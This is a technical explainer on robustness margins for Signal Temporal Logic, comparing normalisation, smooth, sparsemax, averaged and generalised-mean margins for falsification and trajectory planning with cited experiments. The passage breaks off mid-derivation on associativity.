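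Some paths guide the search much better than others. In the example with five gears, hill climbing works well on a path to the speed limit but gets no useful guidance from a path to the gear limit. The method learns which paths to use by Monte Carlo tree search. It runs hill climbing for a while on each path, credits the path with the proportion by which the margin fell, and passes this credit up to the branches that led there. It then spends more time on the branches with the most credit, but occasionally returns to the others. There is one path per predicate, so the extra work grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

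The developers tested the tree search on 30 requirements for the transmission, the fuel control and a free-floating robot, with 30 runs of up to 15 minutes for each requirement. It found violations more often than Breach for 25 of them. For four requirements, including one adapted from the gear example, Breach succeeded in at most two runs and the tree search in at least 29. When the developers rescaled six requirements, Breach's success rate again varied with the scaling factor, while the tree search's did not. For "speed below 135 and engine speed below 4,780", Breach did worst when they multiplied speed by 100, which put both quantities in the thousands, and best when they divided it by 10 or 100.

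Breach did better on four requirements. The difference was small for three and large for the fourth, in which several parts had to fail together and each was hard to violate. No single path was a good guide for that requirement, so the time spent comparing paths was wasted. The method also doesn't support "until" in its general form.

Both methods are designed to find failures, and neither gives a score that could rank P and Q. A path yields a number in km/h if it ends at the speed limit and in metres if it ends at the distance limit. A team that wants to compare runs or optimise a controller still has to put the quantities on one scale.

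### Dividing by a range or a tolerance

The simplest remedy is to divide each predicate's margin by a fixed amount of the same quantity, which leaves a number without units. The ranking then no longer depends on whether the speedometer shows km/h or m/s. It does depend on the divisors, because these also fix an exchange rate:

| Distance margin divided by | Speed margin divided by | 1 m counts as | Combined margin of P | Combined margin of Q | Higher |
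|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 km/h | 1 km/h | 0.8 | 0.7 | P |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 3.6 km/h | 0.56 | 0.7 | Q |
| 100 m (range) | 200 km/h (range) | 2 km/h | 0.008 | 0.007 | P |
| 50 m (range) | 200 km/h (range) | 4 km/h | 0.010 | 0.014 | Q |
| 0.1 m (sensor error) | 1 km/h (sensor error) | 10 km/h | 2 | 6 | Q |

Dividing by the range of a quantity assumes that the range is known and that equal fractions of two ranges matter equally. In the table, replacing a distance sensor that reads up to 100 m with one that reads up to 50 m reverses the ranking of two runs, though nothing else has changed. The engine example shows the same weakness, since one cannot tell from a quantity's range which limit is in danger. The lowest value should not be subtracted before dividing, as is usual when normalising data, because this moves the margin's zero point and its sign no longer matches the verdict.

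If the range comes from recorded data, one outlier can set it. A single faulty distance reading of 1,000 m would shrink all the distance margins in the table's third row by a factor of ten, and distance would then mask speed in nearly every passing run. Choosing a generous range by hand has a similar effect. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) examines an earlier set of margins for German motorway rules, in which fixed constants kept each margin between −1 and 1. For the predicate "the two vehicles share a lane", the constant had to allow for vehicles very far apart sideways, which is rare in real traffic. The margins stayed close to zero on 1,000 randomly chosen moments from recordings of German motorways, covering only 0.47 of the available range of 2.

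A tolerance is often a better divisor than a range because the resulting margin has a direct meaning. Suppose distance readings are accurate to 0.1 m and speed readings to 1 km/h. Dividing by these tolerances gives P a margin of 2 and Q a margin of 6, as in the last row of the table. P's verdict would stay the same even if errors were almost twice as large as expected, and Q's would stay the same even if they were almost six times as large.

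This scale measures how certain the verdict is, not how dangerous the run was. Being 0.1 m too close to an obstacle and driving 1 km/h too fast both score −1, though few people would call them equally bad. A scale that measured danger would have to divide each margin by an amount that matters for safety. For distance, 2 m is an obvious choice, because a margin of −2 m means the vehicle has touched the obstacle. A speed limit has no comparable point at which harm begins, so somebody has to choose that amount.

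Harm may also not grow in proportion to the margin. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) plan manoeuvres for cars that cannot satisfy all their requirements at once. They note that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h may be practically the same, whereas exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. Dividing the margin by a constant cannot express this difference, so they sort the violations of each requirement into numbered classes, whose boundaries can be unevenly spaced. In their example of a car passing a broken-down vehicle, there are three classes of violation for leaving the lane and six for failing to make progress, but only one for a collision, so all collisions count the same.

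Someone still has to choose the boundaries between classes. In one experiment with eight requirements on a simple system, Halder and colleagues set an upper bound of 10 by hand, divided the range below it into equal intervals, and put everything above it into one last class. A bound that is too low groups moderate violations with extreme ones, while one that is too high leaves most ordinary violations in the lowest class. Using more classes reduced the error in their experiment, but the bound still has to be chosen. Halder and colleagues note that weighting the requirements instead often requires normalised margins too, which makes the weights much harder to tune.

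### Squashing margins into a fixed interval

Another common approach is to pass each margin through a function that flattens out at both ends, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which turns any number into one between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. Once rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], the result is the bounded score that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a safety specification. This approach also limits the effect of outliers, since distance margins of 98 m and 998 m both become almost exactly 1.

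On its own, however, squashing does nothing about the scale problem. For any increasing function g,

min(g(a), g(b)) = g(min(a, b)),

so applying the same function to every part gives the same ranking as applying it once to the combined margin. With speed in km/h, tanh gives P a score of 0.66 and Q a score of 0.60. In m/s, P drops to 0.50 and Q stays at 0.60, which is the same reversal as before. To remove it, each margin has to be divided by a suitable amount before squashing, and this brings back the choice between ranges and tolerances.

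The divisor also determines where the function is steep enough to be useful. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, tanh of any number above 20 is exactly 1. If the margins were not divided first, an engine 2,000 rpm below its limit and one 50 rpm below it would therefore get the same score, and an optimiser could not distinguish them. At the extreme, squashing leaves only two values. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues describe this case for requirements that engineers have built as blocks in Simulink. If a tool reads only the final output of the blocks, the search has only a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure to work with.

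### Letting the tester define severity

Claessen, Smallbone and colleagues (2018), in *Using Valued Booleans to Find Simpler Counterexamples in Random Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that no single rule for measuring severity suits every requirement, because severity depends on what the quantities mean physically. They therefore let the tester decide how to measure it. A valued Boolean pairs a verdict, true or false, with a non-negative number for how strongly it holds. The comparison "x at most y" yields "true" with the number y − x, or "false" with the number x − y. The tester can multiply this number by any constant, which Claessen and colleagues recommend when two parts of a formula have very different sizes. Multiplying the speed part of the vehicle requirement by 0.1 would make 10 km/h count as much as one metre. Scaling the number cannot change the verdict, because the pair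 stores the verdict separately.

The tester also chooses how to combine the numbers. One set of operators works almost exactly like the min-max semantics. Another adds up violations over time and across the parts of a formula. If two aircraft must stay at least 1,000 m apart, the tester may decide that a closer approach is always worse, however brief, and choose the first set. For a heating system, total discomfort over time may matter more.

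Claessen and colleagues developed the idea because of a problem with such a heating system. The room had to be within 1 °C of the set temperature once that setting had been constant for 50 minutes. Their tool, QuickCheck, generates random inputs until one fails, then keeps simplifying it as long as it still fails. The simplified test was easy to read, but the temperature was out of bounds for only a single simulation step, which an engineer might dismiss as a glitch. They then defined severity as the error beyond 1 °C, added up over time, and prohibited any simplification that reduced it. This produced a simple test with a clear failure. When they used the maximum error instead, the tool cut the test off at the moment of the largest error, and the temperature was often out of bounds for only a minute or two.

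This approach assumes that the tester knows how severe each kind of violation is and can express it in numbers. Some of the constants have little to do with severity. In "if p, then q", Claessen and colleagues multiply the number for p by 1,000, which they call an arbitrary constant. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, who use valued Booleans for falsification, explain that such a factor encourages the search to make p true before it tries to make q false. This may help the search, but it makes the number a worse measure of severity. A poorly chosen constant is also hard to notice because every verdict remains correct. Adding up the parts lets each one contribute, but it still adds metres to km/h unless the tester has scaled them first.

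### Deriving the margin from predicted behaviour

Lin and colleagues look for a common scale in probability. Their margin for a predicate depends on how likely its current truth value is to last. For the predicate "the two vehicles share a lane", they generate 1,000 movements that the car could make during the next 1.5 seconds and combine them with the recorded movements of the other vehicle. At every step of 0.04 seconds, they count the share of these futures in which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these shares is P, and the margin is

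(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) if the predicate is true now, and minus this amount if it is false.

P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest values of P in the data, taken separately for true and false cases. For a shared lane they are 0.19 and 0.99 in the true cases, so a P of 0.6 gives a margin of about 0.51.

Simulating 1,000 futures takes too long in a moving car, and the real future of other vehicles is unknown. Lin and colleagues therefore train a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to estimate the margin from current measurements such as positions and speeds. Each estimate takes less than 5 milliseconds on average. If the estimate has the wrong sign, they replace it with zero.

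The method requires only a way to check whether each predicate is true, not a hand-made formula for it. It can also account for factors other than distance. The earlier margin for sharing a lane used only positions, so it was the same for a car driving straight ahead and for one drifting towards the next lane. In the new margin, the relative velocity of the two vehicles had a significant effect. The new margins also covered far more of the scale, 1.96 of the available 2 on the same 1,000 moments.

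Lin and colleagues then added the margin to a motion planner's objective and compared its trajectories with those of human drivers in 100 recorded scenes. The requirements were to keep a safe distance, avoid unnecessary braking and obey the speed limit. With the new margin, 88% of the planned trajectories scored higher than the human ones, compared with 54% for the earlier margin. But each planner was scored by the margin it optimised, so these figures do not show which planner drove more safely.

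The scale's usefulness depends on the quality of the prediction behind it. The simulated movements are drawn evenly from wide intervals, with final speeds up to 17 m/s above or below the current one, unlike the behavior of real drivers. A danger that takes longer than 1.5 seconds to develop has no effect on P. The margin also no longer measures how large a disturbance would change the verdict. Lin and colleagues add that other predicates and datasets may need their own carefully designed prediction models.

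Normalising by the extremes of the data also brings back the difficulty with ranges. For "the car is in front of the other vehicle", P runs from 0.05 to 1 in the true cases, so a change of one percentage point in P moves the margin by about 0.01. For "the car brakes abruptly", P runs only from 0.387 to 0.415, and the same change moves the margin by about 0.35. When a formula combines these two predicates, the minimum therefore compares probabilities that have been stretched by very different amounts. Even without the stretching, the margin would not be a utility, because violations with equal probabilities need not be equally bad. A car slightly too close to the one ahead and a car about to hit it would both get the lowest possible margin if both were certain to remain in violation for the next 1.5 seconds.

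## Smooth margins for planning with gradients

Falsification lowers the margin to find failures, whereas planning raises it. A planner starts from a model of the system and looks for a sequence of control inputs, such as accelerations, whose predicted trajectory meets the requirement. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, state the problem in a common form:

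minimise effort − α · margin, subject to the system's dynamics and limits and to margin > 0.

Effort is a weighted sum of squared inputs and states, and α sets how much extra effort a unit of margin is worth. Without the effort term, the planner maximises the margin. If the margin term is dropped instead, it minimises effort among plans whose margin exceeds the threshold. A positive threshold keeps some margin in reserve, for example 0.2 m. If no plan satisfies the requirement, Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, suggest lowering the threshold slightly below zero to allow a limited violation.

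Fast solvers for such problems use the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each input. They work poorly with the exact margin because its gradient can change abruptly. In run P, the values of d − 2 are 3, 1.4, 0.8 and 2.1, so the margin of "always d − 2 ≥ 0" depends only on the third sample, which is the smallest. Once the planner raises that sample above 1.4, the margin depends only on the second, and the gradient jumps from one to the other. A solver designed for gradients that change gradually can zigzag between the two samples or stall.

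### Exact plans with binary variables

One remedy is to keep the exact minimum and maximum and describe them with linear constraints. To make r the minimum of r₁ to r_m, Raman and colleagues give each part a binary variable pᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and require that exactly one of them be 1. They then add two constraints for every part:

r ≤ rᵢ and r ≥ rᵢ − M(1 − pᵢ),

where M is a very large number. For the part with pᵢ = 1, the constraints force r to equal rᵢ. For the others, M makes the second constraint irrelevant. Since r cannot exceed any part, it must be the smallest. The maximum works the same way with the inequalities reversed. If the dynamics and predicates are also linear, a mixed-integer solver can find the best possible plan or prove that none exists.

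The number of binary variables grows with the number of time steps times the number of operators, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with that number. Raman and colleagues tested four formulas over 30 time steps on a trivial system whose inputs directly set the signal. For a formula with nested "eventually" operators, the solver took 0.2 seconds when the constraints encoded only whether the formula was true and 239 seconds when they encoded the margin.

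Many of these variables are unnecessary. A minimum is at least δ exactly when every part is at least δ, so "and" and "always" need no binary variables if the planner only has to raise the margin. "Or", "eventually" and "until" require a choice, but about log₂(n) binary variables are enough to choose among n options. Kurtz and Lin (2022) used both facts in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* to plan for a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit one of two targets and reach a goal within 50 steps. Their encoding reduced the binary variables from 2,616 to 166 and the solving time from 749 to 13 seconds compared with a standard encoding. However, the standard encoding was often faster at 25 steps, and their method still took 23 minutes to solve a 50-step puzzle with keys and doors.

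Other exact solvers may scale better on some problems. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) uses a solver that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic to plan for teams of robots moving between nodes of a graph. This solver was 50% to 96% faster than the open-source mixed-integer solver SCIP, but the commercial solver Gurobi was even faster.

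### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

The alternative is to replace the minimum and maximum with functions that have a gradient everywhere. The most common choice is log-sum-exp:

smooth max = (1/k) · ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·a_m))

smooth min = −(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m))

The sharpness parameter k sets how closely these functions follow the exact ones. The sum in the smooth maximum is at least its largest term and at most m times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

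max ≤ smooth max ≤ max + ln(m)/k.

In the same way, the smooth minimum lies between min − ln(m)/k and min. The error is largest when all the parts are equal.

The exact minimum of run P's four distance values is 0.8. The smooth minimum is 0.14 with k = 1 and 0.7998 with k = 10. With k = 1, the third sample gets 52% of the gradient, the second 28%, the fourth 14% and the first 6%, so the planner improves all four at once. With k = 10, the third sample gets over 99%.

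The smooth minimum never exceeds the exact one, so it errs on the safe side. The smooth maximum can be too high, and this breaks soundness. Suppose a robot must reach gate A or gate B and misses each by 5 cm, so that both margins are −0.05. With k = 10, the smooth maximum is

−0.05 + ln(2)/10 ≈ +0.02,

and the planner accepts a plan that violates the requirement. "Eventually" is more exposed because it takes a maximum over many moments. With 100 equal samples and the same k, the smooth maximum stays positive for misses of up to 46 cm.

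### Smooth margins that stay sound

Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the log-sum-exp minimum but replace the maximum with a weighted average:

(a₁·e^(k·a₁) + … + a_m·e^(k·a_m)) / (e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·a_m))

The weighted average gives the best alternative the largest weight, and it can never exceed the largest value being averaged. For the two gates the result is −0.05, which is exact. Since neither smooth function exceeds its exact counterpart, for any k a positive smooth margin implies that the formula is satisfied. This guarantee requires first rewriting the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, because negating an underestimate gives an overestimate.

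The weighted average can fall when a weaker alternative improves. With k = 10 and two alternatives at 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.476. Raising the weaker alternative to 0.35 lowers the average to 0.473, because the weaker alternative now gets more weight. A planner that follows the gradient can therefore make a fallback option worse.

Gilpin and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle and visit two regions. With k = 1 and random initial guesses, their plans had an average exact margin of 0.17, compared with −0.12 for plans made with log-sum-exp. In another example, a low k made the robot reach its targets early and stay there longer than necessary. They used k = 10 for a robot that had to pass through a narrow tunnel, because a smooth margin far below the exact one can make every route through the tunnel appear to violate the specification.

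Subtracting ln(m)/k from the log-sum-exp maximum also restores soundness. Either repair makes the planner reject some plans that meet the requirement. Han and colleagues avoid this by replacing the maximum with a weighted average of the margins and treating the weights as extra variables in the optimization. The maximum of several margins is at least δ exactly when some set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 gives them an average of at least δ, so the replacement introduces no approximation error. The resulting problem is smooth and needs no binary variables or k.

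The extra variables can make planning slower. On the door puzzle with 50 steps, the exact method took 569 seconds, while the measure of Gilpin and colleagues took 10, although the exact method found a better plan. The mixed-integer solver did not finish within the 600-second limit. In a test with nonlinear dynamics and 100 random starting guesses, the exact method took 3 seconds instead of 11, but it failed to find a plan 19 times instead of 14. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adopts the method because mixed-integer encodings scale poorly to nonlinear systems and smoothing introduces error.

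### Sparsemax margins

Log-sum-exp gives every sample some share of the gradient, however small. Over a long plan, thousands of harmless samples can together outweigh the few that violate the requirement. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-dSTL*, introduced a margin that gives samples far from the extreme no share at all. It starts from the problem

M(a) = the largest value of Σ pᵢaᵢ − (γ/2) Σ pᵢ²,

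over all non-negative weights pᵢ that add up to 1. The first sum favours putting all the weight on the largest aᵢ, and the penalty favours spreading it out. The best weights are

pᵢ = max(aᵢ − θ, 0) / γ,

with the threshold θ chosen so that they add up to 1. These weights are also the gradient, so any part at or below the threshold has a gradient of exactly zero. To get values that never exceed the exact ones, Damera and colleagues use M(a) + γ/(2m) for the maximum and −M(−a) − γ/2 for the minimum. Both lie below the exact value by at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m), which is less than γ/2 for any number of samples. For nested operators, these bounds add up, so the largest possible error is known before planning starts.

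With γ = 1 m, the smooth minimum of run P's distance margins is 0.76 instead of 0.8. The third sample gets 80% of the gradient, the second gets 20%, and the other two get none.

Damera and colleagues tested the margin on a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay out of a red disc until it reached a green one. On the test trajectory, the robot went up to 1.5 cm into the red disc for 21 samples and then waited 2.3 cm outside it. They allowed each smoothing method the same worst-case error of 0.1 m per operator. They then used each margin to plan a corrected trajectory.

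| Smoothing | Margin of the test trajectory (exact: −0.015 m) | Gradient share of the violating samples, 3 s wait | Same, 130 s wait | Exact margin after planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | +0.024 | 68% | 19% | −0.058 |
| Log-sum-exp with ln(m)/k subtracted | −0.076 | 68% | 19% | 0.045 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 100% | 100% | 0.087 |

The path in the first row satisfied the planner's constraint but went 5.8 cm into the red disc, which shows the loss of soundness in practice. The margin in the second row is sound, but the violating samples lose most of their influence as the wait gets longer. Under sparsemax, n samples that are worse than all others by at least Δ together keep at least a fraction nΔ/γ of the gradient, or all of it if nΔ/γ exceeds 1, however long the wait.

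In a second test, a robot arm had to stay out of a zone reserved for a person until it had picked up a component, and the planner started from trajectories that entered the zone too early. For 40-second plans, sparsemax typically needed one or two updates to find a satisfying trajectory, while the sound version of log-sum-exp needed 17 to 20. One version of a generalised-mean margin, which averages over the parts, was as fast as sparsemax.

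Sparsemax also underestimates the margin more than any other method in the table. In the arm test, its estimate was 0.17 below the exact margin, compared with 0.13 for sound log-sum-exp, so a planner using it can reject more plans where space is tight. The planner also can't tell from the zeros in the gradient that a sample is about to become critical.

### Two arms sharing a workspace

The zeros also save computing time. Some solvers need second derivatives for every pair of variables, to describe how the gradient changes. If a sample has no effect on the margin, the program can skip all its pairs. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two simulated seven-joint arms that pass through a shared zone. The zone contains five spherical cells, each with a radius of 3 cm. Only one arm may be in a cell at a time, so each scheduled visit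 has a requirement that keeps the other arm out until the visiting arm has left. Each hand must also come within 5 cm of its waypoints by set deadlines.

The planner worked in steps of 0.02 seconds and started from its previous plan. The table gives solving times in seconds, with the faster of two solver settings for sound log-sum-exp:

| Plan length | Sound log-sum-exp | Sparsemax, zeros not used | Sparsemax, zeros used |
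|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (100 steps) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 4 s (200 steps) | 4.13 | 1.42 | 0.22 |
| 8 s (400 steps) | 10.81 | 2.81 | 0.40 |

Sparsemax was 6 to 27 times faster overall, but skipping the zeros accounts for a factor of only 4 to 7. The rest comes from other differences between the two programs, including the software they used to compute derivatives. When the planner started from a reference motion instead of its previous plan, sparsemax was only 1.5 to 8.9 times faster.

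Damera and colleagues then delayed one arm by 0.28 seconds and let the planner revise a 2-second plan every half second. Excluding the first plan, each revision took 0.09 to 0.47 seconds, within the half-second limit. With log-sum-exp, the solving step alone took 0.49 to 1.45 seconds. All 54 requirements held when checked with the exact semantics, and the arms stayed at least 38 mm apart. Without adjusting for the delay, the arms would have overlapped by 9 mm. The simulation paused during each calculation, so the test left out any effect of the arms moving while the planner worked. With plans of 4 or 8 seconds, some revisions took longer than half a second.

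### The units of the sharpness parameter

An exponent must be a pure number, so in e^(k·a) the units of k must cancel those of the margin a. If margins are in metres, k = 10 means 10 per metre, which is equivalent to k = 0.01 for margins in millimetres.

If an engineer converts the distances to millimetres but leaves k at 10, the largest error for two equal parts drops from 6.9 cm to 0.07 mm, but the gradient again jumps from sample to sample almost as abruptly as with the exact minimum. The calculation may also fail. Run P's margins become 3,000, 1,400, 800 and 2,100, and even the largest exponential, e^(−8,000), is too small for double-precision numbers. A program that applies the formula directly rounds every term to zero and returns a smooth minimum of +∞. Subtracting the smallest margin from all of them before taking exponentials, and adding it back afterwards, prevents this failure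 but not the abrupt gradient.

The opposite mistake is worse for safety. If k is set to 0.01 for margins in millimetres and then used with margins in metres, the error can be as large as 69 m for two parts.

It is safer to choose the acceptable error ε first and then calculate k = ln(m)/ε. For 100 samples and an error of 5 cm, this gives 92 per metre, or 0.092 per millimetre. If operators are nested, their errors add up, so each can use only part of ε. Sparsemax's γ is easier to convert because it has the same units as the margin. In the two-arm experiment, Damera and colleagues set γ to 2 cm and divided both γ and the margin by the same length, 3 cm for cells and 5 cm for waypoints. A formula that mixes metres and km/h needs a common scale before a single k or γ can apply to all of it.

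### Recognising a poor setting

The most useful check is to recompute the exact margin of the finished plan. If the gap between the exact and smooth margins is large relative to the clearance that matters, k is too low. With plain log-sum-exp, the exact margin may even be negative. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) reports that, with one of its smooth measures, the exact margin of the resulting plan was −1.21 at k = 1, 0.18 at k = 3 and 0.42 at k = 9.

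With a sound measure, a low k makes the planner more likely to report that no plan exists, even when a route through a narrow gap would meet the requirement. Another sign of a low k is a score that changes when the engineer samples the same motion more finely. Doubling the number of samples can lower a log-sum-exp minimum by about ln(2)/k.

If k is too high, the program may return infinite or undefined values, or the solver may take tiny steps while the critical sample keeps changing. Different starting guesses may lead to very different plans, although this can happen at any k because the problem usually has several local optima. Welikala and colleagues also adjusted the parameters every 25 iterations of the optimisation instead of fixing them in advance.

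Recomputing the margin at the planner's samples can still miss a violation between them. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) point out in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* that, for "eventually", this check can also reject a good plan because the required event happens between two samples.

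## Averaged and accumulated margins that credit every part

Smooth margins spread the gradient over several samples, but they still approximate the exact minimum or maximum. Mehdipour and colleagues object to the exact value because it masks the other parts of the formula and depends on a single moment, an effect they call locality. A vehicle that passes an obstacle once with a margin of 0.8 m gets the same score as one that drives beside it at that distance for a minute. Halder and colleagues give an example with failing runs. Two cars leave their lane by the same distance to pass a broken-down vehicle and only one returns, yet both get the same margin for the requirement to stay in the lane.

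Several researchers have therefore replaced the minimum and maximum with averages, sums or products. Each resulting score lacks at least one useful property of the standard margin.

### Averaging over time

In 2015, Takumi Akazaki and Ichiro Hasuo added averaged temporal operators to STL for use in falsification. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) describes these operators as weighted averages over time of the ordinary margins of "always", "eventually" and "until". An averaged "eventually", for example, averages the ordinary margins for every deadline within the window, so an early event scores higher than one just before the final deadline. The minimum and maximum remain inside the average, so the score is still hard to optimise with gradients.

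Lindemann and Dimarogonas instead replace the minimum in "always" with the plain average over the samples. For "until", they average the first part's margin up to the moment when the second part takes over, then average the result with the second part's margin at that moment. "And", "or" and "eventually" keep the exact minimum and maximum. For run P, the margin of "always d − 2 ≥ 0" rises from 0.8 m to 1.825 m. Because an average is linear in the samples, planning for a linear system with a formula that contains no "or" becomes a convex quadratic program, which can be solved much faster than a mixed-integer problem.

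This margin is not sound, because it can be positive even when the vehicle violates the requirement. The values 3, 1, −0.5 and 2 average 1.375, although the vehicle came within 1.5 m of the obstacle. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore add constraints that rule out violations and use the average only to choose among the remaining plans.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas compare the two margins on a pump that fills the first of two connected water tanks. The water level must be at least 1 from 144 to 216 seconds and again from 372 to 444 seconds, with a limit on total pumping. The plan with the highest minimum kept the level at least 0.215 above the threshold. The plan with the highest average let it fall to exactly the threshold at 216 seconds, so the slightest disturbance at that moment could cause a violation. But its excess over the threshold, added up over both windows, was 5.12, compared with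 3.01 for the other plan, and it could absorb larger disturbances between 150 and 200 seconds. They suggest using the minimum for safety-critical systems and the average for systems whose constraints are mostly soft.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend averaging to the logical operators and keep soundness. Their arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) margin requires signals normalised to the range from −1 to 1. The predicate "s at least c" has margin (s − c)/2, so margins stay in the same range. For "and" with parts a₁ to a_m, the rule depends on whether every part holds:

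all parts positive: ((1 + a₁) · … · (1 + a_m))^(1/m) − 1

otherwise: (min(a₁, 0) + … + min(a_m, 0)) / m

"Always" applies the same rule to the samples in its window. "Or" and "eventually" reverse the signs in the rule, so they average the positive parts if there are any.

If two parts have margins of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined margin is √(1.1 × 1.2) − 1, or about 0.15. If the parts have margins of 0.1 and 0.9, it is √(1.1 × 1.9) − 1, or about 0.45. The minimum is 0.1 in both cases.

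Mehdipour and colleagues chose a geometric mean for "and" and "always" because it is sensitive to uneven parts, so a single moment near violation should noticeably lower the score. Adding 1 to each part before multiplying largely removes this sensitivity. For parts of 0.1 and 0.9, the AGM value is 0.45, which is closer to the arithmetic mean of 0.5 than to the ordinary geometric mean of 0.3. If 99 of 100 samples have margin 0.9 and one has margin 0.001, the AGM margin of "always" is still 0.89.

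The AGM margin also no longer gives a disturbance size that the verdict is sure to tolerate. Mehdipour and colleagues write that any disturbance up to the size of a positive score leaves the requirement satisfied, but this is false when "and" joins the parts. Parts of 0.1 and 0.9 give a score of 0.45, yet lowering the first normalised signal by only 0.2 brings the 0.1 part to zero.

For "eventually", averaging can make a plan more resistant to noise. Mehdipour and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to visit two square regions within set times. The plan optimised for a smoothed min-max margin crossed the centre of each region at a single step, which gives the highest possible exact margin. The AGM plan stayed in the regions for two and three steps. When they added random noise to the control inputs and ran 100 simulations at various noise levels, the min-max plan failed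 in 58% of them and the AGM plan in 41%. A longer stay gives the robot several chances to satisfy an "eventually" requirement. The result may not carry over to "always" requirements, because a single violation is enough to break them.

The AGM margin jumps where the verdict changes. Parts of 0.001 and 0.9 give a margin of about 0.38, while parts of −0.001 and 0.9 give −0.0005. An optimiser that approaches this boundary from the failing side gets no indication of the large increase in the margin just beyond it.

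### Sums and generalised means

Haghighi, Mehdipour, Bartocci and Belta proposed a cumulative margin, which adds up satisfaction over time. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues explain in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* that the sum is meant to reward signals that satisfy a requirement for longer. A robot that stays in its target region for ten samples scores about ten times as high as one that enters for a single sample. Doubling the sampling rate therefore roughly doubles the score for the same motion.

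Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, use generalised means, a family that includes the arithmetic mean and has the maximum as a limit. Write vᵢ for the size of part i's violation, with vᵢ = 0 if the part holds. With equal weights, and leaving out a small constant ε that smooths the transition at zero, the rule for "and" is:

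all parts positive: (a₁ · … · a_m)^(1/m)

otherwise: −((v₁^(2p) + … + v_m^(2p)) / m)^(1/(2p))

With p = 1, the second line is minus the root mean square of the violations. As p grows, it approaches the worst violation. The margin is sound. Unlike the AGM margin, it has no jump at zero, because the product goes to zero when any part does.

The advantage over the minimum and maximum appears when the part closest to being satisfied cannot improve enough. In an example from Uzun and colleagues, a vehicle travels from (0, 0) to (8, 0) through nine points, with consecutive points no more than 1.5 apart, and must enter a circle at one of them. In the initial guess, the second point is closest to the circle but cannot reach it from the fixed starting point. The sound smooth margin of Gilpin and colleagues, with a sharpness parameter of 25, gives almost all of the gradient to that point, and the planner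 ends with a path that misses the circle. Under the generalised mean, each point's share of the gradient is inversely proportional to how far it is from satisfying the predicate, so the later points also move and one of them enters the circle. Uzun and colleagues acknowledge that starting with a low sharpness parameter and raising it gradually might also help, but they warn that this could disrupt the optimiser's convergence guarantees.

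### Which properties an "and" can have together

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) first list six properties that an "and" operator should have if a learning algorithm is to use its score as a reward. They then work out which operators are possible.

| Property | Meaning for "and" |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The sign of the score agrees with the verdict. |
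| Idempotence and commutativity | Equal parts return their common value, and the order of the parts doesn't matter. |
| Weak smoothness | The score is continuous, and so is its gradient wherever a single part is the smallest. |
| Shadow-lifting | When all parts are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score. |
| Boundedness | The score lies between the smallest and the largest part. |
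| Scale invariance | Multiplying all parts by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number. |

The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. It meets Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition of weak smoothness, although they list it as not weakly smooth. AGM has shadow-lifting but lacks scale invariance, and it is not weakly smooth because it has a jump.

They require only weak smoothness because no operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one part is 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity force the score to be 0, however large the positive part is. Raising either part alone from (0, 0) therefore leaves the score at 0. If the operator were smooth at (0, 0), raising both parts by the same tiny amount would change the score by far less than that amount, but idempotence requires the score to rise by the full amount. The margin of Uzun and colleagues is sound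 and smooth everywhere, so it cannot be exactly idempotent. With their setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, two parts of 0.1 give a score of 0.0999.

Shadow-lifting also rules out associativity, the property that "(a and b) and c" scores the same as "a and (b and c)". Varnai and Dimarogonas compare the parts 1, 1, 1 + ε with the parts 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε, where ε is now any small increase. An associative operator could first combine the two equal parts in each set, which by idempotence would reduce to one. Both sets would then become 1 and 1 + ε and get the same score. But the second set has one more improved part, so under shadow-lifting it should score higher.

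The slopes lead to the same contradiction. Let A be a commutative, idempotent operator on two parts that is differentiable where they are equal, and let s be its slope in either part at (r, r). Since A(r, r) = r, raising both parts together raises the score at the same rate, so s + s = 1 and s = 1/2. If A is also associative, then

A(r, A(r, x)) = A(A(r, r), x) = A(r, x).

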